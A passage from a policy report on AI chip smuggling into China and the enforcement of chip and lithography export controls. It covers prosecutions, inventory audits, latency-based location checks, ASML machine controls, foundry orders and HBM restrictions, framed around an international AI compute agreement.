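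Two cases, servers made by Supermicro and chips allegedly missing from the cloud company Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the count of known chips. If Megaspeed turns out to have kept all its chips, the count falls to 171,000.

CNAS (2025) had earlier extrapolated from known cases to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone. Its median estimate was about 140,000 chips, equal to 10 percent of the training capacity that China acquired that year or 6 percent of its capacity for running models. Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS estimate through 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI also drew on the CNAS model, so the similarity of the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

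The investment bank Jefferies put the number of smuggled Nvidia chips at up to 240,000 in a November 2026 report. Business Today, which relayed the figure, gives no source or method for it and dates the start of the sanctions to 2024 instead of 2022. Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips (not H100-equivalents) had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 211,000 to 1.1 million. Jefferies' maximum is close to the low end of that range, and it deserves little weight without a known method.

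| Estimate | Period | Method | Central figure | Range | Share of China's AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | Known cases adjusted for undetected ones, averaged with an estimate of sales in China | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | About a third of the total |
| CNAS | 2024 | Extrapolation from known cases | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 1 to 40 percent of training capacity acquired that year |
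| Jefferies | Since 2024 | Not stated | Up to 240,000 chips | Not stated | Not stated |

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Megaspeed rents about 86,000 chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, according to Business Today. Those chips may well be outside China, so they do not belong in a total for smuggling.

Trade statistics offer a check on smuggling that is independent of prosecutors and reporters. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs agencies often record the same shipment differently.

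Smuggling also depends on what buyers can get legally. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* reports on a *Financial Times* investigation of the three months in 2025 after the US restricted the H20, which had been the main Nvidia chip China could buy. Epoch AI thinks the restriction increased demand for smuggled chips. An agreement that denied non-party states all AI chips would increase demand in the same way, unless those states could rent computing instead.

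### Two prosecutions

The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American server company. In March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment against Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan-based manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors allege that from about October 2023 the three arranged to sell servers worth $2.5 billion to a company in Southeast Asia, and that most went on to China. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters report the claim that servers worth over half a billion dollars reached China between April and mid-May 2025. The defendants allegedly kept thousands of non-working replicas to show Supermicro's compliance staff.

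Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that he is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Liaw denies the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant, and says an independent review found that its current senior managers did not know of the scheme.

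Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but a court has yet to decide what Liaw did. The number of servers that reached China is also uncertain, and Epoch AI's model allows for between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth.

Officials also blame Nvidia for missing a warning sign. The buyer, a Bangkok company, would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre space in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Nvidia answered that servers help a startup raise money and secure such space, so an ambitious order from a friendly country should not count as a red flag. Both points can be true, but suppliers under an agreement could avoid the dispute by requiring proof of power and floor space before they ship a large order.

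The other case is smaller but further along in court. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that between October 2024 and May 2025 they used false shipping records to export or try to export H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million. More than $50 million in payments came from China, and the authorities seized over $50 million in hardware and cash across the wider investigation. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips as probably having reached China. The headline value of a smuggling case can therefore be much higher than the value of the chips delivered.

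By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. Third countries have also started to act, sometimes under laws other than export controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million. Fraud requires only a lie to the seller, so a government can charge it even if its own law allows the chips to be exported.

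### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars. *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarises a joint statement on the American investigation that the Commerce and Justice Departments released on 16 November 2026. According to the statement, Commerce began investigating possible export violations in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company that month and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the departments announced no charges in the statement.

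Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They did warn her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

Nobody has proved that Megaspeed's chips went to China. The suspicion rests largely on an inventory gap that Bloomberg reported and Epoch AI quotes. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia had not visited. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

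The Jakarta Post's *The National Police raided Megaspeed Jakarta office in early 2026* (2026) adds an unnamed Indonesian official's account. Police searched the company's Indonesian office at the FBI's request and found server racks, apparently still packed, but no chips. The official alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believe much of it then went to China. This is hard to reconcile with the inventory, in which Nvidia had located 63 percent of the chips at Megaspeed's sites.

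Megaspeed says its business is lawful and it cooperated with the inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a count of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A reliable count would show whether any chips are missing, but not where they went.

### Why officials catch smugglers late

Owning an AI chip is legal in most countries, so a customs officer who finds one usually has no reason to seize it. Chips are small, and their owners can resell them several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security needs records from companies and governments in several countries to follow a shipment, and Transformer describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

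Inspection visits to buyers are less effective than they could be because smugglers can deceive the inspectors. Allen describes smugglers who learned of a coming inspection and put copied serial numbers on other servers, so an inspector comparing labels with a list would find no discrepancy.

Officials can often reconstruct past shipments once they catch a repeat offender, but by then the chips are gone. About 29 months passed between the alleged start of the Supermicro scheme and the indictment. That is a large part of a chip's working life, so the first buyers could have gotten much of the use out of their chips before anyone was charged.

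Insiders may notice smuggling that inspectors miss. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that in May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information leads to. The House still had to vote on it.

Even successful smuggling leaves the buyer at a disadvantage. Epoch AI finds that smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and Nvidia refuses to repair or support them. The controls therefore work partly as a tax, which slows a buyer who needs 100,000 chips more than one who needs 100.

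### Registries, audits and location checks

Ansari points out that export controls depend on governments being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. The chip registry in Belfield's plan would partly solve this problem, because someone would have to answer for each missing chip. Inspectors would also compare what they find in a data centre with its usage reports.

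Random audits can find large losses cheaply. If a fraction *f* of an owner's chips is missing and an auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of an owner's chips are missing, checking 60 randomly chosen chips gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If Megaspeed really lacked 50,000 of its 136,000 chips, ten checks would have had a 99 percent chance of doing so. The auditor has to choose the chips from the registry, because an owner could leave the missing ones off its own list. The auditor should also test the chips themselves, because modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically, which a replica with a copied label cannot do.

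A location check uses the same ability from a distance. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. The chip's greatest possible distance is therefore:

distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

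Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark server in Singapore. A reply from there could arrive in 3 milliseconds but would probably take somewhat longer, because network equipment adds delay. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fibre, which lowers the minimum to 13 milliseconds. A reply in 8 milliseconds would therefore rule out China.

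A slow reply proves much less, since the chip could be in China or behind a congested connection in Kuala Lumpur. A chip that its owner has disconnected gives no reply, so the registry would have to treat prolonged silence as a reason for a visit, and some honest owners would get visits too. The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, because another machine with the key could answer in the chip's place.

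Location checks are harder near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a landmark server there could confirm that a chip was on the Vietnamese side only if the chip's reply arrived within roughly a millisecond. A small non-party state surrounded by members would have the same problem on every border. Location checks are therefore better at showing that a chip in Malaysia is not in China than at showing that it is not in a neighbouring country. They also cannot show who is using the chip over a network.

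### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make companies check for diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, drawing on another committee's press release, describes the bill as requiring location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports a weaker text that did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off. Existing security practices could count as compliance, and the commerce secretary could waive some rules that might harm American competitiveness.

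By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to put it in the final version. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A company might therefore comply by keeping good records, without tracking its chips. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the act was likely to become law.

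Nvidia and other companies had objected, through an industry group, that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, but the guilty pleas of Hsu and Sun contradict this. At the end of November 2026 Nvidia changed course and said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for American audits. This greatly weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate. It is harder to know whether the software would work against a customer determined to cheat, and that matters most for smuggling.

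### What a small state could gather

Under the earlier assumptions, a small non-party state would exceed MIRI's training ceiling in a week with the 1,776 chips in the Hao Global case, or within four months with 100 H100s. Quartz mentions a smuggler's order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip including the servers. At that price, 100 chips cost $5 million, which nearly any government could afford.

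Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in four months would take 10,000 H100s and about $500 million. A Gulf state could afford that, and the alleged Supermicro scheme involved about eight times as many chips. The most advanced models need more. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, McGuire, a former White House official, says training or running them takes thousands of chips, perhaps hundreds of thousands. A small state would struggle to smuggle hundreds of thousands of chips, and would find it even harder to hide the power stations and buildings they need.

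A country with hardly any data centres would lack some of China's advantages in smuggling. Smugglers supplying China can hide shipments within an enormous electronics trade, and dozens of sellers compete for customers. An order for 10,000 chips would stand out in the smaller market. But a government can buy through companies abroad, and the networks that supply China could take on a new customer. McGuire expects smugglers to move to other countries now that the November 2026 rule requires licences for the main transit hubs.

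Under a joint agreement, China could become a source of smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that the country had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a third of them smuggled. The smuggled chips are probably absent from any official record. China would have to register them and outlaw the trade in them, which it now permits, or brokers could sell them to buyers in non-party states.

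Audits that would catch large-scale smuggling could easily miss smuggling on a small scale. An auditor would need to check about 3,000 chips from a stock of 100,000 to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 100 were missing. Automatic check-ins from every chip would be more practical, but many older chips may not support them. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world already had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, before any such system existed.

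## Lithography machines and fabrication plants as controlled objects

A state that cannot buy enough AI chips may try to make them in its own fabs or order them from a foreign foundry. Suppliers can refuse to provide the chipmaking machines, the foundry services, or the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that a finished accelerator needs. The machines are much easier to track than chips. Chinese-owned fabs have imported only about 343 immersion lithography machines since 2012, while AI chips already number in the millions.

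### How a machine prints a circuit

A lithography machine prints a chip's circuit onto a wafer one layer at a time. It projects light through a mask, a plate carrying that layer's pattern, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer (VerWey 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*). Lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern before it reaches the wafer. The fab then develops the coating, etches or adds material where the wafer is left bare, and repeats the process with the next mask. A modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres 2026).

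The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure depends on its optics:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Resolution here means half the distance from one line to the next in the tightest pattern. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses on the wafer. The factor k₁ stands for everything else, including the mask, the coating and the angle of the light. It cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, and good fabs get close to that.

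Advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. In air the numerical aperture can't exceed 1, and the best dry machines reach about 0.93. Immersion machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises it to 1.35. With a k₁ of 0.27, the dry machine resolves 0.27 × 193 ÷ 0.93 = 56 nanometres and the immersion machine resolves 0.27 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 39 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* gives a resolution of 38 nanometres for the NXT:1980i, the ASML model that China has bought most.

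Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass both absorb it, so EUV machines use mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses. They make the light by firing lasers at 50,000 drops of tin a second. ASML's standard EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33, and with a k₁ of 0.32 they resolve 13 nanometres. The wavelength is 14 times shorter than DUV's, but the lines are only about three times finer because EUV mirrors focus a much narrower cone of light than DUV lenses do.

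The "7-nanometre" in a process name is a generation label and doesn't measure anything on the chip. The finest metal lines in such a process are roughly 40 nanometres apart, so the machine has to resolve features of about 20 nanometres. An EUV machine can do that in one exposure, but an immersion machine can't.

### How older machines make advanced chips

A fab without EUV can print a fine pattern by splitting it between two or more masks, a technique called multi-patterning. With two masks, it prints every other line, then prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Two exposures, each with a half-pitch of 38 nanometres, give lines with a half-pitch of 19, and four could in theory halve that again.

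Each exposure has to line up with the previous one. Tom's Hardware puts the alignment error, called overlay, at 2.5 nanometres for the NXT:1980i, which is 7 percent of a 38-nanometre line and 13 percent of a 19-nanometre one. Fabs can avoid some of the alignment by coating the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removing the line, so that the remaining film forms two narrower lines. This replaces some exposures with extra deposition and etching, so multi-patterning also increases a fab's need for other foreign tools.

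Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that about a dozen layers of a 7-nanometre chip need two to four exposures each. Doubling 12 of 80 steps adds 15 percent to the total, and quadrupling them adds 45 percent. The load on immersion machines rises by more than that, because cheaper machines print the coarse layers. They estimate this load at one and a half to two times the machine hours per wafer of a fab with EUV.

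Extra steps also spoil chips. If each of 36 additional exposures ruined 1 percent of the dies, 30 percent would be lost. The Chinese foundry SMIC's 5-nanometre process reportedly costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. The cost comparison seems to be per wafer. If so, and if SMIC's yield were 20 percent and TSMC's 80 percent, a working SMIC die would cost nearly six times as much as a working TSMC die.

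A government may pay these extra costs for a while, but they grow with each generation of chips. TrendForce (2025) finds the cost and yield problems increasingly hard to sustain below 7 nanometres, and AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* concludes that China can't effectively make chips below 7 nanometres without EUV. TSMC has made 7-nanometre chips since 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre ones.

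Fabs that have EUV machines still buy DUV ones. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* reports that fabs usually print only the most critical layers with EUV and the rest with DUV. An agreement would therefore have to account for legitimate demand for immersion DUV machines.

### Why lithography is hard to copy

Lithography machines combine more kinds of precision than etching, deposition or inspection tools, which are also difficult machines. ASML's current flagship immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. At that rate they finish a wafer every 11 seconds, and they place each exposure to within about a dozen atoms of its correct position. Etching and deposition tools work on the whole wafer at once and follow the pattern already made by lithography. Inspection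 tools have to find tiny faults but don't have to print anything.

More firms make the other chipmaking tools than make lithography machines. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron compete in etching and deposition, and KLA, an American company, leads in inspection. In 2019, CSET called lithography the primary choke point and these other tools secondary ones. Chinese toolmakers raised their share of their home market from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, mostly outside lithography, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. A supply chain executive told Nikkei, in *Can China build its own ASML?*, that local lithography tools were "still a blank spot".

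Copying EUV would be harder still. VerWey traces EUV research to 1981, but the first electronic devices with EUV-made chips did not go on sale until 2019. ASML itself reportedly makes only 15 percent of an EUV machine and buys the rest of the machine's 100,000 parts from some 5,000 suppliers. The German company Zeiss supplies all the critical optics, and ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business without Zeiss.

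A working machine may not be enough either. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous writer with 30 years in the field, argues that Nikon's immersion machines are as good as ASML's but that Nikon still can't get them into advanced fabs. This barrier is weaker for a government that can order its own fabs to use a domestic machine and can cover their losses.

### How the controls developed

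Ball (2025) told Congress in *Export Control Loopholes* that the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government in July 2019 to keep EUV machines out of China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China at the last minute. One government's refusal was enough because no other company sold the machines.

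The American rules of October 2022 went much further, requiring licences for equipment going to Chinese fabs that made advanced memory chips or logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. They also barred Americans from supporting those fabs without a licence, regardless of who had made the fabs' tools.

The Netherlands and Japan had no matching rules yet. In January 2023 the three governments reached an informal agreement in Washington, which they never published. Japan's controls took effect that July. In September the Netherlands began requiring licences for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines. ASML told investors in January 2024 that it did not expect to get licences to sell those models to China that year, and that this would reduce its sales there by 10 to 15 percent, according to Mint's *US-China tech war*.

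The term "DUV" was too broad to help the negotiators much in deciding which machines to control. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* notes that it covers both a 1988 Nikon machine with a resolution of 500 nanometres and a 2022 ASML machine with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres, as well as everything in between. An agreement would have to specify wavelength, aperture and overlay. Fedasiuk and Torres recommend rules based on such specifications because a machine's capabilities are easier to check than its buyer's stated purpose.

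In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its export licensing to the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i lithography machines. In December the United States restricted exports of more tools, regardless of which chips the buyer said it would make, and of software that could adapt DUV machines for multi-patterning.

### The gap for older immersion machines

The Netherlands still approves some exports of the NXT:1980i to China case by case. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) explains that the controls ban sales to the whole country only for the most advanced immersion machines. They ban sales of less advanced models to particular companies, and most Chinese fabs can still buy them.

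A ban on particular companies is hard to enforce because fabs can share equipment. Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* reports a warning from the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank, that a fab could upgrade a permitted production line, pass a machine or its main parts to a banned fab, or send half-finished wafers back and forth. The House committee found that Lam may have moved some of its sales from restricted companies to newer substitutes that Washington had not yet restricted. Chinese state-owned enterprises accounted for 69 percent of the five main toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, so a restricted fab and an unrestricted one may have the same owner.

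China bought chipmaking equipment heavily while it could, spending $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. Published counts of China's lithography machines differ mainly because they cover different things.

| Figure | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 343 | Tom's Hardware and Lianhe Zaobao, from CTS | ASML immersion machines imported by Chinese-owned fabs, 2012 to early 2026 |
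| About 350 | @lithos_graphein | Immersion machines thought to be in operation |
| More than 300 | IO+ | DUV machines thought to be running in October 2026 |

CTS's total consists of about 270 NXT:1980i machines, 28 newer ones and 45 older ones. It includes machines at memory makers as well as logic fabs, but leaves out foreign-owned fabs in China. It also doesn't subtract machines that owners have retired or re-exported, so the number now working is probably somewhat lower, unless second-hand purchases have made up the difference.

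ASML's China manager gave a much larger figure of about 1,400, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*. This figure includes measuring tools and all types of DUV lithography machines. The 600 in the headline was a mistranslation.

CTS estimates that Chinese fabs imported about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion. ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, so by CTS's estimate China bought about 70 percent and then 68 percent of them. Fedasiuk and Torres also estimate about 90 for 2024, by multiplying ASML's 129 sales by a reported Chinese share of 70 percent. The two estimates may rest on the same information, and Tom's Hardware notes that nobody can reconstruct CTS's yearly figures from ASML's accounts.

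ASML's accounts show unusually high Chinese demand. China's share of the company's system sales was 41 percent in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025, then fell to 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Part of the 2024 peak came from delayed orders. Ninety machines a year may therefore be too high an estimate for future years.

The existing machines could print far more AI chips than China makes. CTS estimates that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators a year, provided the fab has enough of the other tools. Each 910C contains two logic dies, so Huawei's reported target of 1.6 million dies for 2026 would be enough for 800,000 accelerators. Eight machines could in principle do the lithography for that many. Low yields, the other tools and memory must be limiting production more than lithography is.

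New machines would matter more later if China solves those problems. Nick Brown, a co-author of the CTS report, told ChinaTalk that China's present stock of machines could produce only about a tenth as many AI chips as the United States through 2035, even if they made nothing else. In some of his scenarios, China approaches parity within ten years if imports continue at the 2024–25 rate. These scenarios also assume that China masters etching and deposition and prioritizes AI, so they show what the machines would allow and are not a forecast.

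### What happens to machines already installed

A ban on new lithography machines doesn't stop a state from using the ones it already has. ASML's immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and CNAS thinks regular servicing could keep them running for up to 30 years. Without servicing, CNAS expects China's fleet to degrade significantly within a year, but this is untested because ASML has never stopped servicing the whole fleet.

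Without servicing, a lithography machine would probably lose precision first. A machine whose overlay error had doubled to 5 nanometres would be nearly useless for multi-patterning but might still print 28-nanometre chips in single exposures. Ending servicing could then halt production of advanced chips well before production of ordinary ones, which is roughly what the parties to an agreement would want.

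An owner can strip some machines for spare parts to repair others. A country with hundreds of machines could lose most of them and still have enough to meet Huawei's current target, but a small state with two machines would have no such reserve.

The most serious objection to ending service is that suppliers can do it only once. @lithos_graphein argues that ASML's departure would leave about 350 machines for Chinese engineers to take apart, along with operating data that the fabs can't see now. A local toolmaker could use that data to learn how ASML improves its machines. Chinese fabs can already dismantle a machine if they are willing to lose it, but doing so now would also risk their service contract.

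Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, doubt that engineers can learn so much from having a machine. They argue that engineers may learn how the components work from a captured machine, but can't get from it the years of experience in making them work together, or the relationships with suppliers. They are writing about the possible loss of an EUV machine or its parts. Local engineers who had to keep hundreds of DUV machines running for years would learn more.

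Suppliers might therefore gain more by making service conditional than by ending it. ASML's engineers and data could also help inspectors check whether a fab that claims to make simple chips is running the repeated exposures that advanced chips need. The MATCH Act, which the Senate has attached to its annual defence bill, would end all servicing of immersion machines in China.

Withholding software updates gives suppliers less control, because a machine without them keeps working as before and only misses later improvements. Fedasiuk and Torres report that, since the United States restricted such software, Chinese engineers have written their own tools to adapt ASML machines for 7-nanometre chips.

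Controls on subcomponents can slow a state that is building its own lithography machines, but they don't affect machines already installed unless they cover spare parts. Ball told Congress that American and allied firms may still sell China some parts of EUV machines. A state could also smuggle in a machine in pieces, though Fedasiuk and Torres think assembling one would be much harder than buying it whole. With 5,000 suppliers involved, controlling every part would be unworkable. Governments would do better to begin with parts that only one or two firms make, such as Zeiss's optics.

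Withdrawing foreign staff slows repairs but does not stop them, because local engineers take over. The 2022 American rule covers only Americans, so Dutch and Japanese engineers could keep working. A government also cannot take back what its engineers know. Former ASML employees led the Chinese team that built a prototype EUV machine, according to Reuters reporting cited in Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines*.

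### Foundry services and the dies that reached Huawei

A foundry's government has strong control over chips made for foreign designers, because the machines stay on its territory and the foundry can refuse any new order. But this control depends on the foundry knowing who the customer is.

Since 2020, American rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights opened a Huawei Ascend 910B, the predecessor of the 910C, and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC traced the die to orders from Sophgo, a Chinese designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. It stopped supplying Sophgo and told the US government. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The United States put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

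By then Huawei had a large stock of dies. Sources for CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* thought that it might have two million, enough for a million Ascend 910Cs, according to Zafar's summary in *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Zafar's headline figure is lower, presumably because it allows for losses in packaging. One deception at a foundry may therefore have supplied more accelerators than all smuggling, since either figure is higher than Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, although a 910C is weaker than an H100.

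Fedasiuk and Torres write that most of Huawei's 800,000 Ascend shipments in 2025 came from this stock, and that the wafers arrived before American sanctions took effect. The Sophgo orders came years after the ban on supplying Huawei, so for those wafers the claim about timing can be right only if it refers to the later rules on foundries.

A foundry can check more than a chip seller. It receives the chip's complete layout, so it can measure the die, count the transistors, and recognise the repeated matrix units and memory connections of an AI accelerator. It can also ask why a company known for other products wants hundreds of thousands of large dies. TSMC had made Huawei's first Ascend chips before 2020, so it had an earlier Huawei design for comparison. However, foundries promise each customer secrecy and may hesitate to use one customer's files to investigate another.

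A foundry can't see what happens to chips after delivery. The American foundry rule of January 2025 deals with packaging, but the foundry may still not know who really owns the company that designed the chips. Ownership needs the same sort of checks as rented computing.

A single foundry order could give a small state enough chips to pass MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. About 60 dies of the H100's size fit on a wafer, and fabs usually process wafers in lots of 25, so one lot holds about 1,500 dies. If half of them worked and matched an H100, together they could pass the ceiling in about 16 days. A foundry would therefore have to check small orders as carefully as large ones, and small orders from new designers are a normal part of its business.

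### High-bandwidth memory

Those 750 dies would still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An H100 uses five stacks of it, so the customer would have to find 3,750 stacks. The three main HBM makers sell mostly to a few large chip designers and packaging firms. A customer that had deceived the foundry would therefore have to deceive a second seller as well.

The United States began controlling HBM exports to China in December 2024. The rule covers stacks above a set bandwidth per square millimetre, and the threshold was low enough to include every type then in production. Epoch AI finds that HBM is now the key bottleneck in Huawei's AI chip production, which suggests that this control is currently working better than the one on lithography.

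A ban on exporting memory by itself doesn't cover memory inside a permitted chip. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that the H200 contains HBM3e, which American firms may not export to China by itself. Few buyers would take apart an H200 for its memory, since the whole chip is worth more to them. A package with a cheap processor and expensive memory would be more tempting to take apart, so a rule has to cover memory attached to other products too.

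HBM is small and keeps well, so a buyer can also stockpile it before a control begins. China may learn to make more HBM with equipment it already has. Brown thinks the NXT:1980i is good enough to make HBM2E and perhaps some HBM3, which are both older types. In the long run, a control on HBM therefore depends on controlling the machines that make it.

### Equipment or chips

A single lithography machine matters much more than a single chip. CTS estimates that five NXT:1980i machines could print more accelerators in a year than smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, and could do so again the next year.

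Lithography machines are also hard to hide. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and ships in 40 containers, and its owner needs ASML's help to run it. In June 2026 American officials asked ASML whether one had reached China. ASML denied that one had, and no evidence to the contrary has become public. An inspector could settle most questions like this by visiting a few dozen fabs.

Equipment controls work slowly. A state that loses access to new machines keeps the ones it has, and it may buy more as soon as it expects a ban. Fedasiuk and Torres count two years between the first American rules and the Dutch controls on the NXT:1980i, and China used that time to stockpile machines. Governments could easily take longer than that to negotiate an AI agreement, so suppliers would need to stop sales before the talks ended.

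Equipment controls affect many more industries than controls on AI chips. The machines that print Huawei's accelerators also print chips for cars, phones and household goods. Sales to China made up 39 percent of the five main toolmakers' revenue in 2024, and a general ban would put most of that at risk.

The most useful items to control depend on the state. China has fabs and engineers, so controls on new machines and HBM would limit its future production more than a ban on finished chips would. Most other non-party states have no fabs in which to use such machines. For years, nearly all of the limit on their AI would come from controls on chips and foundry orders, while equipment controls would mainly stop them from starting a chip industry.

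Some of those industries are starting now. In May 2026, ASML agreed to help Tata Electronics equip a new fab in Gujarat, India. The plant is meant to make ordinary chips, so a cap aimed only at the largest training runs would give suppliers little reason to object to equipping it.

A fixed low ceiling would make such a sale a bigger problem. Nvidia's V100, a 12-nanometre chip from 2017, is about an eighth as fast as the H100, and on the earlier assumptions about 250 of them could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Immersion machines can make such chips without EUV. This is probably the best argument for extending MIRI's authorisation rule to equipment for making chips at nodes as old as 28 nanometres.

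## Domestic chip production in states cut off from supply

China has gone further than any other state in replacing foreign AI chips with its own, but it still makes them on imported machines. Ball (2025) told Congress that all of China's AI chips and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) depend on ASML's immersion lithography. China's record so far mainly shows what a state can make with foreign equipment it already owns. Making AI chips without foreign equipment is much harder, and China has only begun to try.

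### What China makes now

In October 2026 Zakaria told ChinaTalk that China had roughly one million H100-equivalents of Chinese-designed chips, while the United States had more than 30 million in all. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's current production at 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the American-led supply chain. China's share of production may be lower than its share of existing chips because TSMC made many of Huawei's earlier dies.

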